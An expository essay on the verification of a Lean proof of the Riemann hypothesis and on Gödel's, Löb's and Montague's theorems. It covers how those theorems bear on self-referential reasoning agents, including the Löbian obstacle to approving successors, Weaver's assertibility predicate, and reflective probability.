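Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and Alpöge didn't write it. It requires every number at which the zeta function equals zero to have real part ½, except for the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the number 1, where the zeta function is ordinarily undefined, because a function in Lean needs a value everywhere and Mathlib has to assign it one there. To be sure of the statement, a reader must also check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function and the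 definitions it uses. This is manageable, and Mathlib's maintainers had done it before the proof existed.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of the proof, ran them through Lean's kernel again, and confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of other people compiled the proof without finding an error. Xataka reports that Sutherland's isolated build matched theirs byte for byte, and that nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes using 80 parallel threads.

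These checks came less than four months after the Collatz affair and addressed the same kind of risk. According to the joint announcement that Mint quotes, the Lean organisations checked an inert export of the proof, so no code in the source files could interfere. They used several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. A false proof would have had to get past every kernel. Sutherland put the probability that something was wrong at "approximately zero", which seems right.

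The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The delay gives people time to study the ideas in the proof, which they can't learn from the fact that the kernels accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the proof's methods.

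If Lean's rules allowed a proof of False, every kernel that implemented them correctly would accept it, so adding more kernels wouldn't reveal the problem. The proofs about con-leche and con-ron address this problem. A proof that a checker never accepts a falsehood rules it out, but only for someone who trusts that proof's assumptions, which must go beyond what the checker's own rules can establish.

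## Why a reasoning system cannot prove its own rules sound

Two theorems explain why a checker's own rules can't establish that it never accepts a falsehood. Both are about a formal system S that can express statements about its own proofs.

Gödel's numbering makes such statements possible, because the language of arithmetic contains a formula that means "some number codes a proof in S of the sentence with number x". Logicians call this formula a provability predicate. Like a truth predicate, it applies to names of sentences, but it doesn't obey the truth schema, since a true sentence may have no proof in S.

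Suppose S includes Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers together with the principle of induction. If "provable" means provable in S, then S can do the following:

- Proof checking: if S proves A, it also proves "A is provable", because it can carry out the calculation that verifies the proof.
- Proof joining: S proves that if A and "if A then B" are both provable, so is B.
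- Internal proof checking: S proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is itself provable.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a formal system S can't prove its own consistency if S is consistent, includes Peano arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise. Here "consistent" means that S does not prove 0 = 1.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, expresses the soundness of S with the soundness schema, which consists of all statements of this form:

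If A is provable in S, then A.

Consistency is one instance of the schema. If A is "0 = 1", the instance is "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since S can prove that 0 is not 1, this amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable". Gödel's theorem therefore shows that S can't prove this instance, but doesn't settle whether S can prove others.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Löb showed that S can prove an instance of the schema, "if A is provable, then A", only if S can prove A. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA can prove the conjecture.

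The proof resembles the derivation of 0 = 1 from the Curry sentence K. Choose a sentence A, and assume that S proves "if A is provable, then A". The diagonal construction used for Tarski's theorem provides a sentence H that S can prove equivalent to "if H is provable, then A". Here are the two derivations side by side:

| Curry's derivation | Löb's proof, carried out in S |
| --- | --- |
| K is true. (Supposition) | 1. H is provable. (Supposition) |
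| If K is true, then 0 = 1. (Truth schema) | 2. "If H is provable, then A" is provable. (From 1, because S proves that H implies this conditional) |
| | 3. "H is provable" is provable. (From 1, by internal proof checking) |
| 0 = 1. (Modus ponens) | 4. A is provable. (From 2 and 3, by proof joining) |
| | 5. A. (From 4, by the assumption about A) |
| If K is true, then 0 = 1. (Conditional proof) | 6. If H is provable, then A. (From 1 to 5, by conditional proof) |
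| K is true. (Truth schema) | 7. H is provable. (Line 6 gives us H without suppositions, so proof checking applies) |
| 0 = 1. (Modus ponens) | 8. A. (From 6 and 7, by modus ponens) |

In Curry's derivation, the truth schema lets us move freely between K and "K is true". But Löb's proof moves from H to "H is provable" only after proving H without suppositions, and from "A is provable" to A only at line 5, where it uses the assumption. So the proof shows that S satisfies the assumption only if S proves A, without leading to a contradiction.

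Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is "0 = 1". If S proved its own consistency, it would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Neither theorem gives any reason to doubt that S is sound, and a stronger system may prove that it is. The standard axioms of set theory, for example, prove that PA is sound. A proof in S of its own consistency wouldn't be reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that what a system proves about itself is true. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that the new system is consistent too, even though it proves its own inconsistency.

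### Induction on the length of a proof

There seems to be an easy way for a theory T to prove its own consistency, and Field asks why it fails:

1. All the axioms of T are true.
2. All the rules of T preserve truth.
3. All the theorems of T are true. (From 1 and 2, by induction on the length of proofs)
4. "0 = 1" is not true.
5. T does not prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. (From 3 and 4)

The argument works when one theory applies it to a weaker one. For example, we can extend PA with Tarski's predicate "true₀", which covers the sentences of arithmetic. With suitable axioms for this predicate, and induction for sentences that contain it, the larger theory can prove that PA's axioms are true₀ and that PA's rules preserve truth₀, and therefore that PA is consistent. But the argument doesn't show that the larger theory is consistent, because that theory also has axioms that contain "true₀", and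 the predicate doesn't apply to those.

Suppose T has a truth predicate for all its own sentences. T can then state every line of the argument, but if T is consistent, it can't prove them all, by Gödel's theorem. According to Field, every interesting theory of this kind has to reject line 1 or line 2. Theories with truth-value gaps reject line 1, because they imply that some of their own axioms aren't true. Most other theories accept line 1 and reject line 2, usually because of modus ponens or a rule about truth.

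We can't safely add line 2 as an axiom to a theory that proves its axioms true and lets us infer "A is true" from A, although we can safely add the consistency of PA, which is true, to PA. Adding line 2 introduces no new rules, and the truth of the new axiom follows from the axiom itself. The enlarged theory would therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. This is why Field rejects the claim that all the rules preserve truth, instead of accepting it as an unprovable truth.

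T also cannot prove the weaker claim that rules preserve truth "when it matters", meaning when we can establish the premises. Every line of a proof in T is something T establishes, so the weaker claim is enough for the induction.

Murzi and Shapiro think the argument fails for a different reason. Suppose the first 50 lines of a proof are all true, and line 51 follows from two of them by modus ponens. Saying that "all" the lines are true, in the ordinary sense, joins those two lines only with "and", but without contraction modus ponens requires a stronger conjunction called fusion. We therefore can't conclude that line 51 is true, even though modus ponens preserves truth in the sense they defend.

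Repairing the induction would require a stronger "all" that corresponds to fusion, and there is no accepted theory of one. Elia Zardini has proposed a version, but it uses a rule with infinitely many premises, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to the resulting theory. This reply protects the idea that valid arguments preserve truth, but it doesn't help a program certify itself, because it works by showing that the proof of consistency fails.

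### Montague's theorem about knowledge

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague found a related problem for an agent that reasons about its own knowledge. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) explains why we might want such agents. A robot that can conclude "I don't know how to get from here to Skørping" can look for a map. In a game between Alice and Bob, Alice has to predict Bob's strategy, which depends on his predictions about her, so she is indirectly reasoning about herself.

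Suppose the agent stores its knowledge as sentences, and "the agent knows" is a predicate that applies to names of sentences. The following principles look harmless:

- Truth: whatever the agent knows is true.
- Known truth: the agent knows every instance of the truth principle.
- Arithmetic: the agent knows everything that Robinson arithmetic proves, including the truths of logic.
- Modus ponens: if the agent knows A and knows "if A then B", it knows B.

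Montague proved that Robinson arithmetic together with these four principles is inconsistent. To see why, let U be the sentence "The agent does not know U".

1. Suppose the agent knows U. Then U is true, so the agent doesn't know U. This is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't know U.
2. This reasoning used only logic, an instance of the truth principle, and the fact that U amounts to "the agent does not know U". The agent knows all of these, so it also knows the conclusion, that it doesn't know U.
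3. But that conclusion amounts to U, so the agent knows U. This contradicts step 1.

If "the agent knows A" means "A is provable in PA", the principles of truth, arithmetic and modus ponens all hold, because PA is sound. The known-truth principle fails, because it would require PA to prove its own soundness schema. Provability in a sound system therefore behaves much like knowledge, except that the system can't prove that whatever it proves is true.

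Switching from knowledge to belief doesn't avoid the problem. In 1980 Richmond Thomason gave a similar proof about belief, which doesn't assume that the agent's beliefs are true. Bolander proved a further theorem that also doesn't assume the agent believes its own beliefs to be true. Each column of this table lists a set of principles that is inconsistent with Robinson arithmetic:

| Principle | Montague | Thomason | Bolander |
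| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent believes is true. | yes | | |
| The agent believes that what it believes is true. | yes | yes | |
| The agent believes arithmetic and logic. | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent's beliefs obey modus ponens. | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent never believes both A and "not A". | | yes | yes |
| If the agent believes A, it believes that it does. | | yes | yes |
| If the agent doesn't believe A, it believes that it doesn't. | | | yes |

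For the last column, let U be the sentence "The agent doesn't believe U." If the agent believed U, it would believe both that it believes U and that it doesn't. It never has contradictory beliefs, so it doesn't believe U. It notices this and comes to believe "I don't believe U", which is equivalent to U, so it does believe U after all.

Self-reference can occur by accident, even if designers plan to keep sentences like U out of the agent's memory. Bolander imagines a robot that knows the positions of some coloured blocks and has never come across a striped one. Its programmers let it store the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block", and they count a sentence as being about the block if it contains the block's name. The stored sentence contains that name, so it is also about the block. If the robot knows the sentence, then the sentence is true and the robot knows nothing about the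 block, including that sentence. The programmers can avoid this contradiction by defining "about" differently, if they notice it.

### How AI researchers responded

Montague suggested treating such notions as operators, which attach to a sentence directly, as "not" does, without naming it. This blocks the usual construction of U, which depends on names. Grim (1993) quotes Montague's remark that the operator treatment allows "perfectly natural" interpretations. But the simplest operator languages can't generalise about sentences. They can express "Alice knows that it is raining" but not "Alice knows something that I don't".

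Many AI researchers followed Montague's advice. *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality* (Perlis, 1986) objected that the theorem had diverted research towards weak and complicated formalisms. It argued that a consistent treatment with predicates is possible, and that operators are no safer once the language allows self-reference. A later paper, *Languages with Self-Reference II*, emphasises that an agent's beliefs can change over time. An agent might not believe a sentence at noon, notice this, and a minute later believe "I didn't believe that sentence at noon". No contradiction follows, because the two facts concern different times.

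Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in the 1980s that the predicate approach is consistent if the principles cover only sentences with counterparts in the operator language. Bolander looked for weaker restrictions by graphing which sentences depend on which others. Grim calls the standard lesson about predicates and operators "at least seriously incomplete", and *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* argues that the usual reading of the theorem relies on a further assumption. Given these replies, Montague does not seem to have refuted the predicate approach, but an agent with restricted principles still can't apply them to everything it can say.

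### An agent that builds a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for an agent that wants to replace itself with a better version. In a simple form of the problem, the agent reasons in S and may take an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a successor that reasons in the same system and follows the same rule. To approve this, the agent would like to argue as follows:

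1. The successor acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe. (From the successor's design)
2. So if the successor takes an action, "that action is safe" is provable in S. (From 1)
3. If "that action is safe" is provable in S, then the action is safe. (Soundness schema)
4. So every action the successor takes is safe. (From 2 and 3)

The agent can prove lines 1 and 2 by examining the successor's program, but by Löb's theorem it can't prove line 3 unless it can already prove that the action is safe. It could do that by working out exactly which actions the successor would take, but then there would be little point in building a more capable successor. The agent therefore needs line 3 for actions it hasn't examined, so it can't approve a successor with the same standards of proof as its own.

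The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let S₀ be PA, and let each Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ together with the soundness schema for Sₙ. An agent that reasons in S₃ can prove the soundness schema for S₂, so it can approve a successor that uses S₂. That successor can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀. After that, each new successor would have to work with only a part of PA.

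Starting higher up doesn't prevent the descent. Suppose the first agent uses a system that combines S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. It can approve a successor that uses S₁₀₀₀ or S₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but that number must be finite, and each later successor must use a lower one. Mathematicians can continue the series beyond the finite numbers using ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals is finite too.

The weaker systems also prove fewer theorems. A Goodstein sequence consists of whole numbers that typically grow enormously and then fall to 0. For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, but it can't prove that this happens for every starting number. S₁ can prove the general statement, because PA proves that each instance is provable in PA, and S₁ adds the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. If an agent that uses S₁ builds a successor that uses PA, the successor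 can't prove the general statement, even though self-improvement should make an agent more capable.

### Four ways to know of a proof without being able to use it

The problem arises even when a system doesn't build successors. Weaver considers a machine M that reasons in S and may perform a certain action only after proving a sentence A. In four cases, it seems that M should be able to act, but it can't under this rule.

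In the first case, M's assistant, which also reasons in S, reports that it has proved A. M can conclude that A is provable in S, but without the soundness schema it can't conclude A. M has to ask for the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

M can have the same difficulty with its own proofs. It might find a short proof that S contains a proof of A, even though the proof of A itself is far too long to write out. M has then shown that it could prove A in principle, but it still can't act.

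M's designers can easily solve both cases by changing its instructions so that whenever A permits an action, "A is provable" permits it too. This doesn't make S any stronger. The designers rely on their own belief that S is sound, and M doesn't have to prove it.

The third case involves a general statement. Suppose M may act once it has proved "for every n, A(n)", and it has proved only "for every n, A(n) is provable". PA is in this position with Goodstein sequences. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design S so that it always proves the general statement in such cases. Weaver shows that no consistent system can do this if it includes PA and a program can recognise its axioms. Let A(n) say that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Then S can reason as follows:

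- If n doesn't code such a proof, a calculation will confirm this, so A(n) is provable.
- If n does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and everything is provable, including A(n).

Either way A(n) is provable, so S proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". But "for every n, A(n)" means that S is consistent, which S can't prove. The earlier change to M's instructions doesn't help, because M has proved only that each instance is provable, not that the general statement is.

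The fourth case, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, involves a disjunction. Suppose M's instructions accept A, "A is provable", "'A is provable' is provable", and so on. M might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to prove any of the sentences on this list. Again, the consistency of S provides an example. If S is inconsistent, it proves everything, including its own consistency. So S can prove this sentence:

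S is consistent, or "S is consistent" is provable in S.

If S is sound, it can't prove the first part, by Gödel's theorem, and it can't prove the second part because that part is false. Yet both parts seem to let M rely on the consistency of S.

S proves the disjunction whether or not S is consistent, so the proof is no evidence of consistency. M's designers should therefore be careful about letting M act on the disjunction, because they would be relying entirely on their own confidence in S. That confidence may be reasonable when S is PA, but nothing M has proved justifies it.

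Weaver shows that M could turn a theorem into a falsehood if it simply deleted every mention of provability and acted on what remained. PA proves that if "PA is consistent" is provable in PA, then so is "0 = 1". Deleting the references to provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

Adding a truth predicate doesn't solve the problem either. If the predicate covers only the original system, M can't use it to justify proofs that use the predicate. In any case, Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system, so no consistent addition to S can give M the soundness schema for everything it can then prove.

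### Do the theorems limit real AI systems?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to proof assistants such as Lean, but this rarely matters in practice because users can make stronger assumptions or trust the rules without proof. Someone in M's position can also obtain the assistant's proof and check it.

It is less clear how the theorems apply to a language model. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) treats the reasoning part of each model as a formal theory and assumes that the theory is consistent, includes enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise. A strengthened form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then implies that the theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence. Majumdar concludes that however far models expand, each will leave some logical task unsolved.

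These assumptions need an argument, but the paper only notes that they are standard in logic. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, and they don't accept everything that follows from what they have written. The set of all sentences a model might assert, together with their consequences, would probably be inconsistent, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply. A model can also correctly write "PA is consistent" without deriving it from anything.

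The reasoning also contains a mistake. Majumdar states that if a model's theory proves or refutes a sentence, the model counts as having solved it, and then infers that the model can't solve a sentence its theory leaves undecided. This is like arguing that all whales are mammals and dogs are not whales, so dogs are not mammals. The conclusion would follow if proving or refuting a sentence in the theory were the only way to solve it, but someone who doubts the comparison would deny that.

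Even if we accept the conclusion, it means only that each model leaves some sentence undecided, possibly a different one each time. A later model might decide every sentence that an earlier one left undecided. The undecided sentences could also be so unusual that nobody would ever ask about them.

Majumdar's other main result, about diminishing returns, doesn't depend on these theorems. Majumdar measures a model by the share of a fixed collection of tasks it can solve, and assumes that later models can still solve everything earlier ones could. Since the share can't rise above 100%, the gains must eventually approach zero. This is true, but it doesn't determine how soon the gains will become small or how many tasks the models will be able to solve by then.

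The successor problem would matter most for an agent that could act only on formal proofs and had to prove in advance that all its successors' actions would be safe. Companies don't build language models this way. A developer who replaces one model with another relies mainly on tests and experience. These may be inadequate for other reasons, but they don't require a proof of soundness. The problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described is that the most straightforward mathematical model of a self-modifying agent can't approve a successor as trustworthy as itself. They didn't claim that it would prevent anyone from building AI.

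The difficulty also depends on requiring proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that Löb's theorem doesn't create the same obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities. But removing this obstacle doesn't guarantee that such agents can trust their successors, and Armstrong didn't show that they can.

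## Ways for a system to rely on its own proofs

Weaver proposes that a machine like M should reason with a notion weaker than truth. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics that means a proof, in the sense of an argument that really establishes its conclusion, whether or not anyone could write it in a particular formal system. Weaver adds "is assertible" to the language of arithmetic as a new predicate, which can apply to sentences that contain it, and gives it these axioms:

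| Axiom | What it says |
| --- | --- |
| Capture | If A, then A is assertible. |
| Modus ponens | If "if A then B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible. |
| And | "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are. |
| Or | "A or B" is assertible exactly when at least one of them is. |
| All | "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n. |
| Some | If A(n) is assertible for some n, then "for some n, A(n)" is assertible. |

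We can justify capture by requiring every proof to be recognisable as a proof. Anyone who has a proof of A can then show that A is assertible.

The converse, "if A is assertible, then A", is missing because it would be circular as a general principle. Weaver calls it release, and accepting it means affirming that all proofs are correct, including proofs that use release. Its absence looks odd, since a perfect justification ought to guarantee truth, and Weaver agrees that once we have proved that a particular sentence is assertible, we should be able to infer that sentence.

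Weaver also uses intuitionistic logic, and so gives up excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. Purported proofs can refer to one another, so whether one is correct may depend on whether another is, and we can't assume that every question about assertibility has an answer. Weaver keeps excluded middle for sentences of pure arithmetic by adding those instances as axioms.

### "I am not assertible"

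Let Q be the sentence "Q is not assertible". We can reason as follows:

1. Q. (Supposition)
2. Q is not assertible. (From 1, because this sentence is Q)
3. Q is assertible. (From 1, by capture)
4. Not Q. (From 1 to 3, because the supposition led to a contradiction)
5. "Not Q" is assertible. (From 4, by capture)

We can't finish the argument as we would with the Liar, by inferring from Q's falsity that Q is assertible and therefore true. Line 4 is the statement that it is not the case that Q is not assertible, and intuitionistic logic doesn't let us cancel the two "not"s. Even if it did, we would need release to get from "Q is assertible" to Q. We can conclude only that if Q is assertible, so is 0 = 1, because "not Q" is assertible too.

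Adding release would restore the paradox. "If Q is assertible, then Q" and line 4 together imply Q, the claim that Q is not assertible. This contradicts line 4.

Excluded middle would also cause a problem, because it would let us prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. If Q is assertible, then 0 = 1 is assertible. If Q isn't assertible, then Q holds, which contradicts line 4, and everything follows from a contradiction, including that 0 = 1 is assertible. This result isn't quite a contradiction, but it makes the predicate useless.

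Q is also a Curry sentence. In Weaver's system, "not A" is short for "if A then 0 = 1", so Q amounts to "if Q is assertible, then 0 = 1". Weaver leaves out the step in Curry's derivation that goes from the supposition that K is true to K itself.

### Proving that every theorem is assertible

Let S be a formal system in the language of arithmetic that includes PA, and let S⁺ be S together with the new predicate, its axioms, and induction for sentences that contain it. S⁺ also has a final axiom, which says that all its other axioms are assertible. S⁺ can then carry out the induction on the length of proofs that fails for truth:

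1. All the axioms of S⁺ are assertible. (The final axiom covers the others, and capture covers the final axiom)
2. Modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. (Modus ponens axiom)
3. All the theorems of S⁺ are assertible. (From 1 and 2, because modus ponens is the only rule)

This is one general theorem, whereas the soundness schema consists of infinitely many separate statements.

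The next step in the argument about truth was that "0 = 1" is not true. If S⁺ is consistent, it can't prove the corresponding claim that "0 = 1" is not assertible, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. More generally, S⁺ can't prove of any sentence that it is not assertible, because its axioms would all hold if "assertible" applied to every sentence.

S⁺ can, however, prove that "S⁺ is consistent" is assertible. Let A(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S⁺". As in M's third case, the system proves that A(n) is provable for every n. By the theorem above, A(n) is assertible for every n. The axiom for "all" then makes "for every n, A(n)" assertible, and that sentence means that S⁺ is consistent.

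This proof is not evidence that S⁺ is trustworthy. Suppose S consists of PA and the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". S⁺ still proves that its own consistency is assertible, but it also proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible.

The reassurance has to come from a theorem that Weaver proves about S⁺ from outside. If S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S⁺ doesn't prove A, that A is assertible, that "A is assertible" is assertible, and so on. The proof sorts sentences in stages, a little like Kripke's. It starts by marking false equations as false, and it marks "A is assertible" as false at the stage after it marks A. Weaver then checks that no axiom ever gets this mark and that modus ponens never leads from unmarked sentences to a marked one. As the example shows, the theorem requires S to be sound, not just consistent.

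### Acting on what is assertible

Under Weaver's rule for action, if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This resolves all four of M's difficulties. If an assistant reports that A is provable in S⁺, M can infer that A is assertible and act. It can do the same when it could find a proof of A but not write it out. If M has proved that every A(n) is provable, then "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. If M has proved "A, or A is provable", then A is assertible, by capture if A holds and by the theorem about provable sentences if A is provable.

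The rule lets M move from "provable" to "assertible" but not back, so M still can't delete every mention of provability. Deleting them all could turn a theorem into a falsehood.

The rule lets M act on A even when it can't derive A. Suppose an action is safe only if S⁺ is consistent. M can act at once because it can prove that "S⁺ is consistent" is assertible, but it could prove this just as easily if S⁺ were inconsistent, so the proof gives M no reason to think that the action is safe. The designers do have a reason if they believe that S is sound, because M will then never prove that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. They had to trust S anyway, so the rule seems acceptable for conditions stated in arithmetic. For conditions about the physical world, they would need a similar theorem for a richer language.

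Weaver's earlier systems allowed inferring A from a proof that A is assertible. With that rule, M could derive the sentence "S⁺ is consistent" itself. This wouldn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the sentence is about the system without the extra rule.

### Endless lines of successors

Building a successor is harder because an agent has to approve all of the successor's actions in advance. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to use the successor only to prove theorems and forbid it to act. The first agent then takes every action itself and can rely on the rule above.

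Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted successors that act for themselves. Their 2013 paper contains two constructions in which each agent can justify activating the next, without end, while no agent's power to prove things falls below a chosen level. One works roughly like this. Agent number n reasons in a system Tₙ, which consists of PA and the following assumption for each sentence A:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then if A is provable in Tₙ₊₁, A.

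For any particular n, a calculation settles whether n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no n does, so each agent can prove the soundness schema for the next agent's system.

These systems are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, and let n be the smallest. Tₙ would then add nothing to PA, Tₙ₋₁ would add only that Tₙ is sound, and so on back to T₀, so T₀ would be sound. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would also prove that, by calculation, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

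The drawback is that every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If an agent assumed that ZFC was consistent, it would know that the line of trust never ends, and an argument like the proof of Gödel's theorem derives a contradiction from this. So each agent concludes that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, although it can prove of any specific number that the number doesn't code one.

An agent could act on this mistake. Suppose it has to make sure that a button is eventually pressed. It considers counting upwards and pressing the button when it reaches a number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. It can prove that this plan will work, but if ZFC is consistent, the agent will count forever and never press the button.

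Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that their methods only partly address the underlying puzzles. Weaver calls the constructions clever but thinks they have "a nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

Weaver's own solution is similar. Each agent acts only after proving that, if it takes the action, its goal is "assertible κ times over". This means that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on κ times, that the action achieves the goal. The first agent uses κ₁ and the second κ₂, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent knows that the second acts only after proving that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over. Since whatever is provable is assertible, the first agent can conclude that the goal is assertible κ₂ + 1 times over, which is the κ₁ it needs to approve the second agent. The second can approve the third in the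 same way, and all the agents reason in the same system.

No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because the numbers would have to keep decreasing forever. But any finite collection of the equations has a solution, and a proof can use only finitely many of them, so the equations lead to no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. The drawback is that nobody can state exactly what standard an agent's actions have to meet.

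### Separating knowledge from belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for principles of knowledge and belief that an agent can hold without Löb's theorem making its beliefs inconsistent. The standard logic of belief doesn't meet this requirement if the agent can form self-referential sentences. That logic rules out inconsistent beliefs, and the agent believes everything the logic proves, so it believes that its own beliefs are consistent. It must then also believe that 0 = 1, just as a formal system that proves its own consistency must also prove that 0 = 1.

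This result needs a version of the internal proof checking that Löb used, namely that an agent who believes A believes that it does. Philosophers call this positive introspection. Ahrenbach drops it for both knowledge and belief, and also drops the principle that an agent always knows what it doesn't know. The main principles left are these:

- Whatever the agent knows is true.
- Whatever the agent knows, it also believes.
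- The agent has no contradictory beliefs.
- If the agent believes A, it doesn't believe that it doesn't know A.

Ahrenbach calls the last principle "Reasonable Belief". If you believe that the ferry leaves at nine, you needn't believe that you know it, but you shouldn't believe that you don't know it. The stronger principle, that you believe you know whatever you believe, would bring back positive introspection, because you believe whatever you know. A second version of the logic requires only that an agent who believes A doesn't *know* that it doesn't know A.

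Dropping introspection blocks Löb's theorem but not Montague's argument about knowledge, which needs only that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. Ahrenbach's logics keep both principles, so Montague's sentence U, "The agent does not know U", still leads to a contradiction.

Ahrenbach remarks that self-reference together with the principle that knowledge is true "seems to yield inconsistency", but both logics keep the principle. To show that they avoid Löb's theorem, Ahrenbach describes small models in which it fails. Those models contain no sentence like U, and no model of these principles could. So the logics are "Löb-safe", but they aren't safe for the self-referential agents they are meant for. One could repair them by forbidding self-reference about knowledge while allowing it about belief, or by giving up the principle that knowledge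 is true. Ahrenbach considers the second option but sets it aside as contrary to the whole history of Western philosophy.

### Probabilities about probabilities

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. They developed the idea at a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

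Write P(A) for the probability that the system gives to A. The system's language contains the symbol P and can apply it to sentences that contain P. The key principle is that for any fractions a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, if P(A) is 0.7, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(A) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P(A) is exactly 0.7. Christiano and the others proved that, for any consistent theory stated without P, some assignment of probabilities gives the theory's axioms probability 1 and obeys both this principle and the laws of probability.

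To see what happens to the Liar, let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1".

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the principle, the system is certain that P(G) < 1. But that is G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So P(G) = 1. The system is certain of G, and is therefore certain that P(G) < 1, which is false.
3. Since P(G) is above 0.999999, the system is also certain that P(G) is above 0.999999, and likewise for every other fraction below 1.

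The system therefore treats P(G) as less than 1 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than every positive fraction. This is a mistake, but no measurement of finite precision could reveal it. The principle has to use "<" rather than "=" because a system that knew P(G) was exactly 1 would contradict itself.

The system in this example is certain of G without being certain that it is certain. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a short proof that we can't add the principle that anyone certain of A is certain of being certain of A. Suppose we add it, and the agent is certain of G. Then the agent is certain that it is certain of G. It is also certain that G is false if it is certain of G, so it is certain of "not G". It can't be certain of both, so it isn't certain of G. But this is what G says, so we have proved G. The agent is certain of whatever we can prove, so it is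 certain of G, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of the added principle, so it doesn't rule out an agent that obeys the principle without being certain of it.

The 2013 system can't be certain of its own key principle either. It is certain that P(G) < 1. If it were also certain of the principle, it would be certain that "P(G) < 1" has probability 1, and therefore that P(G) = 1. It would then be certain of a contradiction. So the probabilities it assigns to statements about its own probabilities are almost right, but it can't fully affirm that they are. The proof also shows that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them.

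Replacing truth with probability doesn't help if the probabilities are supposed to settle every question of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions for a language that combines arithmetic with empirical terms. The functions fix the meaning of the arithmetical words, so every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. If a formula of arithmetic could define such a function, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. So no formula can define the whole function, even though one can define its values for simple empirical sentences, and these determine all the others. The 2013 result avoids this problem because its probabilities can leave some truths of arithmetic uncertain.

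### Agents that don't prefer to modify themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent given the chance. They give several theorems about when such trust holds, and describe them as mathematical sketches.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit themselves to before learning anything about their situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you know that the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. But being the sort of agent who pays is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. An agent that looked only at its present situation would refuse, and would therefore have a reason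 to modify itself before the toss into one that pays.

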